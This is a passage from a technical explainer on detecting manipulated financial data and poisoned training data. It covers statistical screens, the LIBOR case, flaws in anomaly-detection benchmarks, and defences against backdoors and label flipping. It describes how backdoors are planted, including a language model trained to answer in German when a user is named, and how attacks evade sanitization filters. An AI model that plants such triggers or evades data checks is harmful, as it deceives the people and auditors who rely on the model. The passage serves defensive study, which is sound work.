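Suppose the company has a second class of shares, as in the earlier example, and the difference between the two classes' daily returns has a standard deviation of 0.1%. The one-off change causes a difference of about ten standard deviations on day 5 and another in the opposite direction on day 6. The drift adds one standard deviation a day to the difference. A CUSUM on the differences, with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5, detects the drift after about ten days on average and gives a false alarm about every four years.

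The table shows the largest result for each test.

| Screen | Alarm line | True prices | Misplaced decimal | One-off change | Daily drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low | Close outside range | Inside | $90.11 below the low | Inside | Outside on days 8 and 10 |
| Price implied by options | $0.20 | 0 | $90.81 | $1.01 | Over the line from day 3 |
| Median of five closes | 5 | 0.7 | 55 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
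| Return divided by volatility | 4 | 1.4 | 88 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.05 | 27 | 1.9 | About 900 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Second share class | 4 on one day, or CUSUM of 5 | Usually below both | Thousands | 10 | CUSUM alarm after about 10 days |

The comparisons with outside prices catch both subtle alterations, which tests on the stock's own closes miss. But few companies have a second actively traded share class to compare against. For an ordinary stock, the checker might instead subtract the part of each return that the market explains. If the market explains 30% of the variance, the remaining volatility is still 0.84%, so the one-off change is only 1.2 standard deviations.

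Real events can also make related series diverge. A takeover offer may favour one share class, for example, so the checker has to look for news before treating a gap as an error.

### Digit tests

In many collections of amounts that range from tiny to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers whose first digit is *d* is log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The checker compares these shares with those in the file. People who invent numbers often get the shares wrong, especially if they keep amounts just below an approval limit.

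Suppose a file has 10,000 genuine payments that follow Benford's law. About 458 of them should start with 9, with a standard deviation of 21. Adding 100 invented payments of €9,500 raises the count to about 558, which is hard to explain by chance. In a file of a million payments, the standard deviation is 209, and the same 100 payments would go unnoticed. Splitting the file by branch or employee would reveal them if they all came from the same one.

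The test doesn't work on data with a narrow range. In the example, seven of the ten true closing prices start with 1 and three start with 9, so they violate Benford's law badly. The test also can't detect a changed label or a small change to an amount that leaves its leading digits the same.

### Isolation forests and reconstruction errors

An isolation forest looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. It picks a feature at random, such as the payment amount, and splits the records at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting until each record is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth, then repeats the process with many trees. Unusual records need fewer splits. A common choice is 100 trees, each built on 256 randomly selected records, with the score

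2<sup>−(average number of splits) / 10.2</sup>.

A record that needs 10.2 splits, which is typical, scores 0.5, and one that needs four scores 0.76.

In the example with the misplaced decimal, the false returns are −90% and +903%, and the genuine ones are all between −1.3% and 1.4%. A random split separates at least one false return from the genuine ones 99.7% of the time. The returns from the one-off change are in the middle of the others, so they take as many splits to isolate as genuine returns do.

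An isolation forest is more useful for payments, where it can combine amount, time, merchant and account age. It tends to miss groups of similar false records, because each has close neighbours. Some software also requires the checker to specify what share of the data is anomalous. If the checker enters 1%, the software will flag 1% of the records even in a clean file.

An autoencoder learns to compress a record or a stretch of prices into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The checker flags whatever the autoencoder rebuilds badly, for instance anything whose reconstruction error is larger than 99% of the errors on the training data. An autoencoder can learn how dozens of features normally move together and flag a combination that breaks the pattern. Its settings include the length of the price stretch and the amount of compression.

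A network trained to rebuild its input has little to learn from the returns of a single stock, which are mostly noise. Its best guess for each return is close to zero, so its error is roughly the size of the return. The one-off change therefore reduces the error on day 5 from 0.59 to 0.40 percentage points, which makes the false value look more normal than the true one. A network trained on poisoned data may also learn to rebuild the false records.

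None of these screens would detect a changed fraud label unless the checker included labels in the test. One simple test is to compare how often investigators confirm alerts as fraud. If an investigator's colleagues confirm 20% of similar alerts, the investigator should confirm about 200 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 13. An investigator who closed 60 real frauds as false alarms would stand out clearly, but one who closed ten would not.

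### When a crash looks like an error

A checker who deletes every extreme return also deletes real crashes. Suppose a stock's daily returns follow the *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom from the earlier examples. Only 0.3% of them are more than five standard deviations from the average, but these account for a quarter of the variance. Deleting them lowers the measured volatility from 1% to 0.87%. A risk model would then be trained on data with no daily fall of more than 5%, although the stock falls that far about four times in ten years.

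If a screen keeps every extreme return, an attacker can add a false one. Raising the alarm threshold during a crisis, as a volatility model does, also lets an attacker make larger changes undetected, and no single threshold solves both problems.

The threshold is better used only to decide what to investigate. A real crash usually comes with heavy trading, falls in related stocks and matching prices from other sources, while a mistyped price usually reverses the next day and leaves the volume unchanged. An exception occurred during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40, briefly traded at one cent. The price looked like a typing error, but the trades did take place, and the exchanges cancelled them afterwards.

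The checker should keep the original value, the decision and the reason for it. When the evidence is unclear, training the model with and without the value shows whether the decision affects the model. Automatic deletion creates another way to manipulate the data, because anyone who can change the deletion threshold can remove inconvenient losses without editing a price.

### LIBOR

LIBOR is a useful test case because investigators later documented many small false values. Each day, sixteen banks estimated the interest rates at which they could borrow dollars. Thomson Reuters, which collected the estimates, discarded the four highest and four lowest and averaged the other eight. The FSA, then the UK's financial regulator, wrote in its *Final Notice* (2012) against Barclays that Thomson Reuters checked the submissions only for "gross errors".

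*The Wall Street Journal* published doubts about Libor in April and May 2008. That August, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three co-authors circulated an early version of *Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012), which covered January 2007 to May 2008. The early version reported anomalies in individual banks' quotes but no effective manipulation of the rate's overall level.

Three months before the Barclays settlement, *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012) examined the one-month dollar rate by dividing the standard deviation of the middle eight quotes by their average. From August 2006 to August 2007, the result was almost zero because most banks submitted the same number day after day. On 9 August 2006, twelve of the sixteen banks quoted 5.330%, a figure none of them had used since June.

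After considering several explanations, Abrantes-Metz and Metz concluded that an explicit agreement was the most likely one, but stressed that a screen can't prove an agreement. Banks with different risks shouldn't all have identical borrowing costs. If the banks had been learning from one another's published quotes, the quotes should have converged gradually, but they converged abruptly, and nobody outside a bank could see its quote until the rate was set.

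They also asked what had changed in August 2006. An innocent answer is that the Federal Reserve paused after two years of interest rate rises. It did so on the afternoon of 8 August, after that day's LIBOR had been set, and then held its target at 5.25% for more than a year. This gave every bank a reason to change its quote the next morning and then keep it steady. The pause doesn't fully explain why the quotes matched to a thousandth of a percentage point, but it makes the case for an agreement between the banks much weaker.

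A steady rate also causes problems for digit tests. Abrantes-Metz and Villas-Boas, in *Tracking the LIBOR Rate*, compared the second digits of daily rates from 2005 to 2008 with Benford's law and found significant departures in two periods. But a rate that stays near 5.3% for a year has 3 as its second digit nearly every day, whether or not anyone manipulates it.

Emails, instant messages and the testimony of Barclays employees proved that the bank had manipulated its LIBOR submissions. The FSA counted at least 173 requests from traders for particular dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. In March 2006 one submitter told a trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. In December 2006 Barclays lowered its three-month quote by half a basis point on the one day a trader had requested, then raised it again.

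These small changes mattered because the contracts were so large. In March 2006 a trader wrote that about $80 billion of his desk's contracts depended on the next three-month rate. On that amount, one basis point for three months is worth $2 million. If one of the middle eight banks lowers its quote by a basis point and stays in the middle group, the average falls by an eighth of a basis point, which is worth $250,000. The effect can be larger when quotes are far apart. In a simulation, Braml (2016, *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates*) found that a single bank could strongly influence the rate.

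The screen found banks quoting suspiciously similar rates, but the FSA used messages to prove a different kind of manipulation, in which one bank moved its own quote slightly to suit its traders. The FSA did find traders coordinating with other banks, but mostly over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for euros. It also found that from September 2007 to May 2009 Barclays took possible bad publicity into account in its LIBOR submissions, and that managers gave instructions to lower them. The first study had found no effective manipulation of the overall level during much of that period, so a clean result from a screen was not a good reason to trust the submissions.

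The submissions became much more informative once the messages had identified the dates and directions. Without the messages, a checker would not have known which days to compare. The FSA compared 111 requests with Barclays' dollar submissions. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. That is roughly 78 matches and 16 mismatches, more than six standard deviations from an even split. This figure overstates the evidence, because some requests covered consecutive days and a trader might ask for a low rate when rates were falling anyway.

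A later study, *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, examined submissions from 2001 to 2012. It found stronger evidence of manipulation at banks that regulators later punished, and none after the investigations began in 2010. Statistical tests can therefore detect such patterns, particularly with a long data history and a specific theory of who gains.

### Why older benchmark scores misled

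Researchers compare anomaly detectors on public time series with labeled anomalies. Until recently, many published scores were far too high.

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that many of the series used to test detectors were trivial. One line of code solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a popular Yahoo collection, which was competitive with most of the complicated methods in the literature. The line flagged a change from one point to the next if it exceeded a threshold based on the recent average and standard deviation of such changes, much like the volatility screen above. For more than half the collection, a single fixed threshold was enough. A high score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good. Wu and Keogh chose the best settings for each series using the known answers, so their result doesn't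 show that the line would work on new data.

They also found wrong labels. In one Yahoo series, the labeled anomaly was part of a constant stretch, and a detector that flagged another part of the same stretch would lose points. In some NASA series, a single labeled anomaly covered more than half of the test data. Anomalies also tended to come near the end of a series, which helps any detector that flags the last data points.

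A scoring rule called point adjustment made matters worse by counting a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it. Suppose 5% of a series is anomalous, in stretches of 200 points, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. It has an 87% chance of flagging at least one point in any given stretch. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies found and has a maximum of 1, is about 0.84 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

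In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos confirmed the problem by ranking a random score against 32 real detectors. Under point adjustment, the random score came 26th, ahead of several real detectors. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series with corrected labels. They recommend a measure that is based on precision at every possible threshold, has some tolerance for flags just outside an anomaly, and gives a perfect detector a score of 1.

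The best average score was 0.42 for single series and 0.31 for several series measured together. Isolation forests scored 0.30 and 0.20, and autoencoders scored 0.26 and 0.30. Sub-PCA, which did best on single series, is an old statistical method that flags stretches that don't fit the main patterns in the data. It scored 0.93 on one collection and 0.01 on another, so its average doesn't reliably predict how it would do on a particular firm's data.

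Large pretrained models may score well because they have already seen the test data. MOMENT, a general time-series model, averaged 0.39 on the single series after further training, but only 0.14 on series known to be missing from its original training data. KShapeAD, an older method without pretraining, had a smaller drop between the same two groups of series, from 0.40 to 0.32.

Newer studies still find large differences between datasets. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment. *Anlu* (2026) compares several pretrained detectors, and the best-ranked one has F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.91 depending on the collection. In *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026), eleven methods score between 0.02 and 0.69 on a similar measure, but the test has only three series, all from collections that Wu and Keogh criticised. According to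 *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), surveys of the field agree that no detector works best on all data.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Finance makes up a small part of these benchmarks. TSB-AD includes a set of stock trades on which every detector scored at least 0.69 and the best scored 1.00. The set is probably easy, because 9.4% of its points are anomalies and even the detector with the worst overall average scored 0.75 on it.

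Another data set, "CreditCard", is much harder. The best detector scored 0.10 and most scored 0.02 or 0.03. Liu and Paparrizos describe it as network traffic, but its 284,807 records match a well-known public file of European card payments, so this is probably a mistake. Only 0.2% of its records are anomalies, which is closer to what a fraud team would see.

Poisoned records may be rarer than the anomalies in benchmark data. In TSB-AD's univariate test series, an average of 4.5% of the data is anomalous. Suppose that at this rate a detector finds half the anomalies and half its flags are correct. If only one value in 10,000 has been altered, and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, only 0.2% of its flags will be correct, with about 470 false alarms for each altered value it finds.

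Each series in the benchmark also starts with a training portion that contains only normal data, as *PaAno+* (2026) notes. Someone who suspects that their training data is poisoned doesn't have this advantage, because they can't assume that any part of it is clean unless they have a trusted snapshot from before the attack.

Most of the anomalies in the benchmark are machine faults, irregular heartbeats, unusual web traffic or artificial changes added by researchers. A few come from attacks, such as those on a water treatment system, but those attacks were designed to disrupt the system, not to evade the detectors being tested.

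Liu and Paparrizos's label cleaning also removed some of the hardest cases. When every detector missed a marked anomaly and similar patterns occurred elsewhere in the series, they treated the label as poor and excluded the series. This is sensible for a general benchmark, because such labels are often wrong. But a careful attacker would choose false values that resemble the rest of the data, so the benchmark leaves out the kind of anomaly that someone checking for poisoning most needs to find.

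## Using a trained model to find suspicious training examples

A loan that defaulted but is recorded as repaid can pass all the screens described so far. Its features are genuine, and "repaid" is the most common label in the file. A checker may still find it by training a model on the suspect data and looking for records that the model fits badly, that it processes unusually, or that have an unusual effect on its decisions. The model learns from the false records too, so every such method relies on an assumption about how false records differ from genuine ones. The methods below were designed for separate records, such as loans or images, and work less well on forecasting models, whose training examples overlap.

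### Trimming the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues, who attacked models of loan interest rates, also proposed a defence called TRIM for linear models that predict a number. The checker estimates how many records are false and then takes four steps:

1. Leave out that number of records at random and fit the model to the rest.
2. Calculate the model's error on every record in the file.
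3. Keep the records with the smallest errors, leaving out the same number as before, and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Suppose a file contains six similar loans. Four are genuine, with interest rates of 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%, and two are false, with rates of 25%. The simplest model predicts the average rate. If TRIM starts with the loans at 11%, 12% and 13% and one of the false ones, the average is 15.25%. The four loans closest to that are the genuine ones, so TRIM drops both false loans and predicts 11.5%, the correct average for the genuine loans.

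If the false rates are 14% instead, the four loans that fit together best are those at 12%, 13%, 14% and 14%. TRIM may end up keeping these and predict 13.25%, which is further from the truth than the average of all six loans (12.3%). The method therefore works only if false records have large errors under a model that fits the genuine ones.

This assumption held in the tests by Jagielski and colleagues. On all three of their datasets, including the loans, TRIM's mean squared error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, even when a fifth of the training data was false. Some older defences did worse than no defence. But the attacks were chosen for the damage they did to undefended models and were not designed to get past TRIM. TRIM also needs to know the number of false records, which a lender would have to guess. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding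 Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with seven types of model on more datasets, again including loans, and some models were still significantly less accurate after the cleaning.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. For a share 1 − α of the genuine records, the error of the best trimmed model is at most

1 / (1 − α)

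times the error of a model trained on clean data. If 20% of the file is false, α is 0.25, so the error is at most a third higher on three quarters of the genuine records. The guarantee doesn't cover the other quarter, which could include every borrower of the type an attacker cares about. It also applies to the best possible choice of records to drop, and TRIM doesn't always find that choice.

### Comparing each label with its neighbours

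For labels such as "default", a checker can compare each record's label with those of the most similar records. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, give each record the most common label among its nearest neighbours if a large enough share of them have it. This assumes that the neighbours of a record with a changed label are labelled correctly.

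In one experiment with models trained on 100 examples from each of three public datasets, flipping the 20% of labels that did the most damage multiplied the error by between 2.8 and 6.0. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on two datasets and close to it on the third. In all three datasets, however, the rarer label made up at least 37% of the examples, and defaults are usually much rarer than that.

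Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans to similar borrowers, of whom 200 (2%) defaulted. Someone then flips 1% of the labels at random. A checker looks at each loan's ten nearest neighbours and flags the loan if at least nine have the opposite label.

| What happened | What the file says | Loans | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | Default | 98 | 95 |
| Defaulted | Repaid | 2 | 0 |
| Defaulted | Default | 198 | 191 |
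| Repaid | Repaid | 9,702 | 0 |

The check finds 95 of the 100 changes, but two thirds of the loans it flags are genuine defaults by borrowers who looked safe. The check is still useful if someone looks up the 286 flagged loans in the payment ledger. Relabelling the flagged loans automatically would leave only ten defaults in the file. Paudice and colleagues expect relabelling to affect similar shares of genuine records in both classes, but this can't be true when one class is so rare.

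The check also misses both defaults that were recorded as repaid, which is the change someone hiding bad loans would make. In the earlier example of 120 defaults hidden in a group of 1,000 similar borrowers, it would flag none of the 120 but about 65 of the 80 defaults still recorded correctly. Relabelling those 65 as repaid would help the attacker by reducing the recorded default rate from 8% to 1.5%.

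### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer. If a trigger determines the answer for the poisoned records, their activations may differ from those of genuine records with the same label, even if the inputs do not.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this difference one label at a time. Let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> be the activations of record *i* and *m* the average for all records with its label. After subtracting *m* from each record's activations, the checker finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each record's score is

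*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*) · *v*)².

For example, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8), a record whose activations differ from the average by (3, 4) scores (1.8 + 3.2)² = 25. A record that differs by (4, −3) is equally far from the average but scores zero. The checker removes the highest-scoring records, one and a half times as many as an attacker could plausibly have added, and retrains the network.

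Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adding 250 false images, equal to 5% of the genuine images in the target class, was enough to plant a backdoor. The method removed most or all of the false images, and the retrained networks misclassified images with the trigger hardly more often than a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed when applied directly to the images.

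The method assumes the poisoned records are numerous enough, or different enough from the genuine ones, to determine the direction *v*. If they make up a share ε of a label's records and their average is a distance *D* from the genuine average, they add ε(1 − ε)*D*² to the variance in that direction. Suppose *D* is 11 times the standard deviation of the genuine records. At a share of 5%, the poisoned records add 5.7 times the genuine records' variance, so *v* points towards them. At 0.01%, they add about 1% of that variance, and *v* will probably reflect some ordinary difference between customers. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if *D* is at least √(6/ε) standard deviations, which is 11 for a share of 5% and 245 for 0.01%. They didn't look for the smallest sufficient distance, so the method may work at smaller distances too.

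Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, assume that poisoned records form a separate, smaller cluster. For each label, they reduce each record's activations to ten numbers, then split the records into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this separated poisoned images from genuine ones almost perfectly, while clustering the raw images was only 59% accurate.

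The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the checker has to decide whether the smaller one is poisoned. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison mostly split 85 to 15. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one group and see how it classified the records left out. It usually gave genuine records the label they already had and backdoored ones the label they had before the attack.

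This test could easily mislead a bank. Suppose 85% of its recorded frauds involve stolen card numbers and 15% involve criminals taking over accounts. The two types may well form separate clusters. A model trained without the account takeovers might classify them as legitimate, and the bank would delete its only examples of that kind of fraud.

Later studies found cases where the clusters don't separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering fails when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, although Tran and colleagues used some triggers of this kind successfully. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked at backdoors that arise without any attack and found that many clean sets of images split into clusters more distinctly than sets that contained such backdoors.

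### Measuring a record's effect on the model

An influence estimate measures how much a prediction would change if a record were left out of training. Analysts can obtain it by retraining the model without the record or, with less computation, by approximating the result.

A single record often has too little influence to notice. In the group of 1,000 borrowers with 120 hidden defaults, deleting one false record raises the recorded default rate from 8.00% to 8.01%. Deleting all 120 raises it only to 9.1%, because 80 defaults remain among 880 loans. A lender that rejects groups above 10% would still approve this one. The lender would have to correct the 120 labels to recover the true rate of 20%.

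In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) look for groups of records that strongly affect predictions for one another. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images, and estimated how much including each image changed the prediction for every other image. They then searched for the group with the strongest mutual effects and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in the results. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding one more example with the trigger changes predictions more than adding one with any other equally common feature.

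The table shows how often the retrained networks correctly classified CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger. In the attacks with correct labels, the attacker added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class.

| Labels of poisoned images | Poisoned share | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
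| Wrong | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | 83% |
| Wrong, second trigger | 1.5% | 50% | 49% | 78% | 84% |
| Wrong, second trigger | 5% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 84% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct | 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 85% |

The influence method worked in all eight settings but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two to three percentage points. Activation clustering did little in most settings. Spectral signatures failed in three of the four settings with wrong labels, much worse than in the original paper, though Khaddaj and colleagues used their own implementation. Another existing method, which assumes that learning from poisoned images doesn't help a model classify clean ones, matched the influence method in most settings.

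In the second setting, the influence method failed at first. Khaddaj and colleagues trained each network on half of the data, which already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. The trigger therefore seemed to have no effect. Training each network on 30% of the data solved this, but they could see that something was wrong because they knew which images were poisoned. The method also takes a lot of computing time. If a bank's model takes one minute to train, 100,000 training runs take 69 days on one machine.

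### Attacks designed to pass the filters

The strongest evidence against relying on filters comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which tests five filters on linear models that sort examples into two classes. Two filters measure, in different ways, how far an example is from the centre of its class. The other three use its distance from its nearest neighbours, its loss under a model trained on all the data, and how well it fits the main patterns in the data.

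The attacker could add false examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, so a perfect filter could have removed nearly all the false examples. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error under every filter. The last column shows the error under the filter that worked best.

| Dataset | Training examples | False examples added | Error on clean data | Error after the attack |
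|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 54 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 124 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, good or bad | 25,000 | 750 | 11.9% | 29% |

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. The new attacks succeeded partly because their false examples were close together, so each had near neighbours and the model fitted them better, which kept their loss low. The attacks also kept the false examples within the limits set by the other filters. Koh and colleagues suggest that the spam and film data were easier to attack because those datasets have thousands of features and their two classes are harder to separate.

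This attacker arguably had an unrealistic amount of information. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and how the defender trained the model, and designed the examples to pass these filters. The paper's tests partly support this objection. When the defender trained the model differently from what the attacker expected, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not. Koh and colleagues also point out that an attacker could leave a larger safety margin against the loss filter. They found that attackers who could change only labels did much less damage, which should somewhat reassure a bank worried about a dishonest fraud investigator.

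Keeping the filter secret protects least against insiders, who may have written it or be able to run it on their own changes. The duplicate and ledger checks described earlier might work better, since invented loans would have to pass them too, whereas the false emails didn't have to make sense to a human reader.

Attackers can also adapt to methods that use activations. In 2018 Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering, though they called for more work on the question. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate in many earlier attacks. It then introduced attacks that reduced the separation while keeping the backdoor, and defences that depended on the separation performed poorly. Newer work still assumes that poisoned and clean examples separate. *Optimizing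 Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to identify poisoned samples.

### A backdoor or a real pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that better methods can't remove the need for assumptions, because a backdoor can be identical to a genuine pattern. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in a large image collection without changing any labels. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to classify a new picture as a cat if it contained a hat. But a collection in which many cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect. Models trained on the unaltered collection are already more likely to classify a picture as a tennis ball if one is added to it, whatever else the picture shows.

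Suppose 300 payments of €49.90 to online shops are all labelled "legitimate", and a bank's fraud model learns to pass any payment like them. They may be subscriptions to a popular service, or someone may have planted them. If the records are the same in both cases, no calculation on them can show which explanation is true, and the bank would have to ask the shops or the customers.

Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by arguing that any stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor. This justifies investigating strong features but not deleting them automatically, because one of the strongest features in fraud data may be a known criminal habit, such as making a tiny test payment before a large one.

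Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. A detector must classify a dataset that is equally likely to be clean or to contain poisoned records. It is given the exact distribution of clean records, but not how the attacker chooses poisoned ones. If there are infinitely many possible records, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. This holds even if the distributions of clean and poisoned records hardly overlap.

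If there are *M* possible records, with *M* large, a detector that is wrong with probability at most *a* against every attack needs at least about

√(β*M* ln(1/(2*a*)))

records, where β is the largest allowed overlap between the two distributions. For a loan file with ten features that each take ten values and a yes-or-no label, *M* is 20 billion. With an overlap of 10% and an error rate of 5%, the detector needs at least 68,000 loans, which many lenders have. With twenty such features, it needs 6.8 billion.

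The number is so large because the attacker may draw false records from a secret subset of the possible ones. Each false record looks normal on its own, and the subset becomes visible only when records repeat. Real attackers are more limited, because they want a particular result and can reach only some of the data. Pichler and colleagues state that detection can still work in specific cases. Their result rules out a universal detector, so buyers should ask a vendor who claims to find any backdoor which assumptions about the attacker the product depends on.

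They also complain that researchers test almost all defences only on models that contain a backdoor and don't report how often the defences raise false alarms on clean models. A bank needs the false-alarm rate most, because the great majority of its datasets are probably clean.

### Which assumptions a bank could defend

A bank can reasonably assume that honest mistakes are scattered and fit the model badly, so trimming and neighbour checks are worth running for data quality alone, as long as someone investigates the flagged records before changing them. That assumption is hard to justify when an attacker concentrates changes on one group, because the model's predictions and the labels of neighbouring records then match the false labels.

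Whether poisoned records form a visible cluster depends on their label. If 2% of a million payments are fraudulent, 200 false records labelled "fraud" make up 1% of that label, but 200 labelled "legitimate" make up only 0.02%. Someone who wants frauds to pass would add records labelled "legitimate", which are much harder to see. Many fraud and credit models also use decision trees, which have no activations to cluster, so the bank would have to train a neural network just for the check.

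Limits on which records an attacker could alter are easier to justify, because the evidence for them comes from contracts and access logs instead of the suspect data. If a dishonest broker, branch or investigator can alter only the records they handle, the bank can retrain its model leaving out one source at a time and compare the decisions. With 200 sources, this takes 200 training runs instead of 100,000.

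Suppose one collections office handled 600 of the 1,000 loans in the earlier example and recorded all 120 of its defaults as repaid. With the office's records, the group's recorded default rate is 8% and the model approves similar borrowers. Without those records, 80 of the remaining 400 loans defaulted, so the rate is 20% and the model rejects similar borrowers. The checker can find the affected borrowers by comparing the two sets of decisions, without knowing beforehand which borrowers to look at.

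The bank would still have to check its ledger, because the office might really have recovered all those debts. The comparison also fails if several sources cooperate, or if the attacker is an engineer who can edit the whole table.

### Why a batch can't be judged alone

A checker could test each new delivery of data before adding it to the archive by training a model on the delivery alone and seeing whether it learns anything harmful. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can miss a backdoor, because poisoned data that has little effect alone may become effective when someone adds clean data.

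In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

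The same thing happened in a small image classifier, which is closer to the models banks use for payments and loans. The poisoned examples were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. The training data also included correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%.

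Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose a model predicts a behaviour from two features, the task and the trigger:

behaviour = *a* × task + *b* × trigger.

In the poisoned data, both features and the behaviour are always 1. This implies only that *a* + *b* = 1, so the model may attribute the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples have the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which implies that *a* = 0, so the model has to attribute all of the behaviour to the trigger.

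For a bank, this weakens the argument that a large archive of genuine records dilutes a few false ones, because the genuine records may also provide the contrast that makes a trigger effective. It also makes quarantining a new delivery of data less useful if the checker examines only that delivery. A better test is to train one model on the existing archive and another on the archive plus the delivery, then compare their decisions.

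These results do not mean that every harmless-looking batch is dangerous. Clarke and colleagues did not test financial data, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the German experiment, it disappeared when they removed the trigger from the poisoned data. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, as new payments from an existing supplier normally would.

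Comparing the two models reveals a backdoor only if some of the test records contain the trigger. The new delivery should contain the trigger, so the checker can score its records with the model trained on the archive and investigate any whose labels differ from the model's predictions. This can catch frauds labelled "legitimate", but not a trigger planted in payments that really are legitimate.

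## Why these checks weaken on forecasting models

Researchers designed most of the methods in the previous section for separate records, such as loans or photographs, but the training examples of a forecasting model overlap. A fund that trains a model on daily returns might use 12 days as the input and the next 12 as the answer, then move this window forward one day to make the next example. The model may also forecast many series, called channels, at the same time, such as one per stock. Overlapping windows and large numbers of channels both make a small change harder to find. Detection is also harder because the answers are continuous numbers and the process that generates them changes over time.

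### One false value in up to 24 examples

If each window covers 12 past and 12 future days, a single false return appears in up to 24 training examples, 12 times as an input and 12 times as part of the target. A false closing price changes two neighbouring returns, so it affects up to 25 examples.

When training windows overlap, one false value may appear in 24 of them. Deleting one suspicious window, or leaving it out to estimate its influence, then achieves little because the other 23 still contain the value. Comparing a window with its nearest neighbours can also fail when a series is smooth, as price levels and traffic counts are, because the nearest neighbours are usually the windows that start a day earlier or later, which contain the same error. Overlap also weakens mathematical guarantees, since a guarantee that tolerates 100 false examples may cover only four altered values if each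 one appears in 24 examples.

Deleting every window that contains a false value can be just as bad. If someone overwrites 11 consecutive days out of every 33, only 22 clean days separate the altered stretches. Every 24-day window then contains a false value, so the checker would have to delete the entire training set.

### One altered series among a hundred

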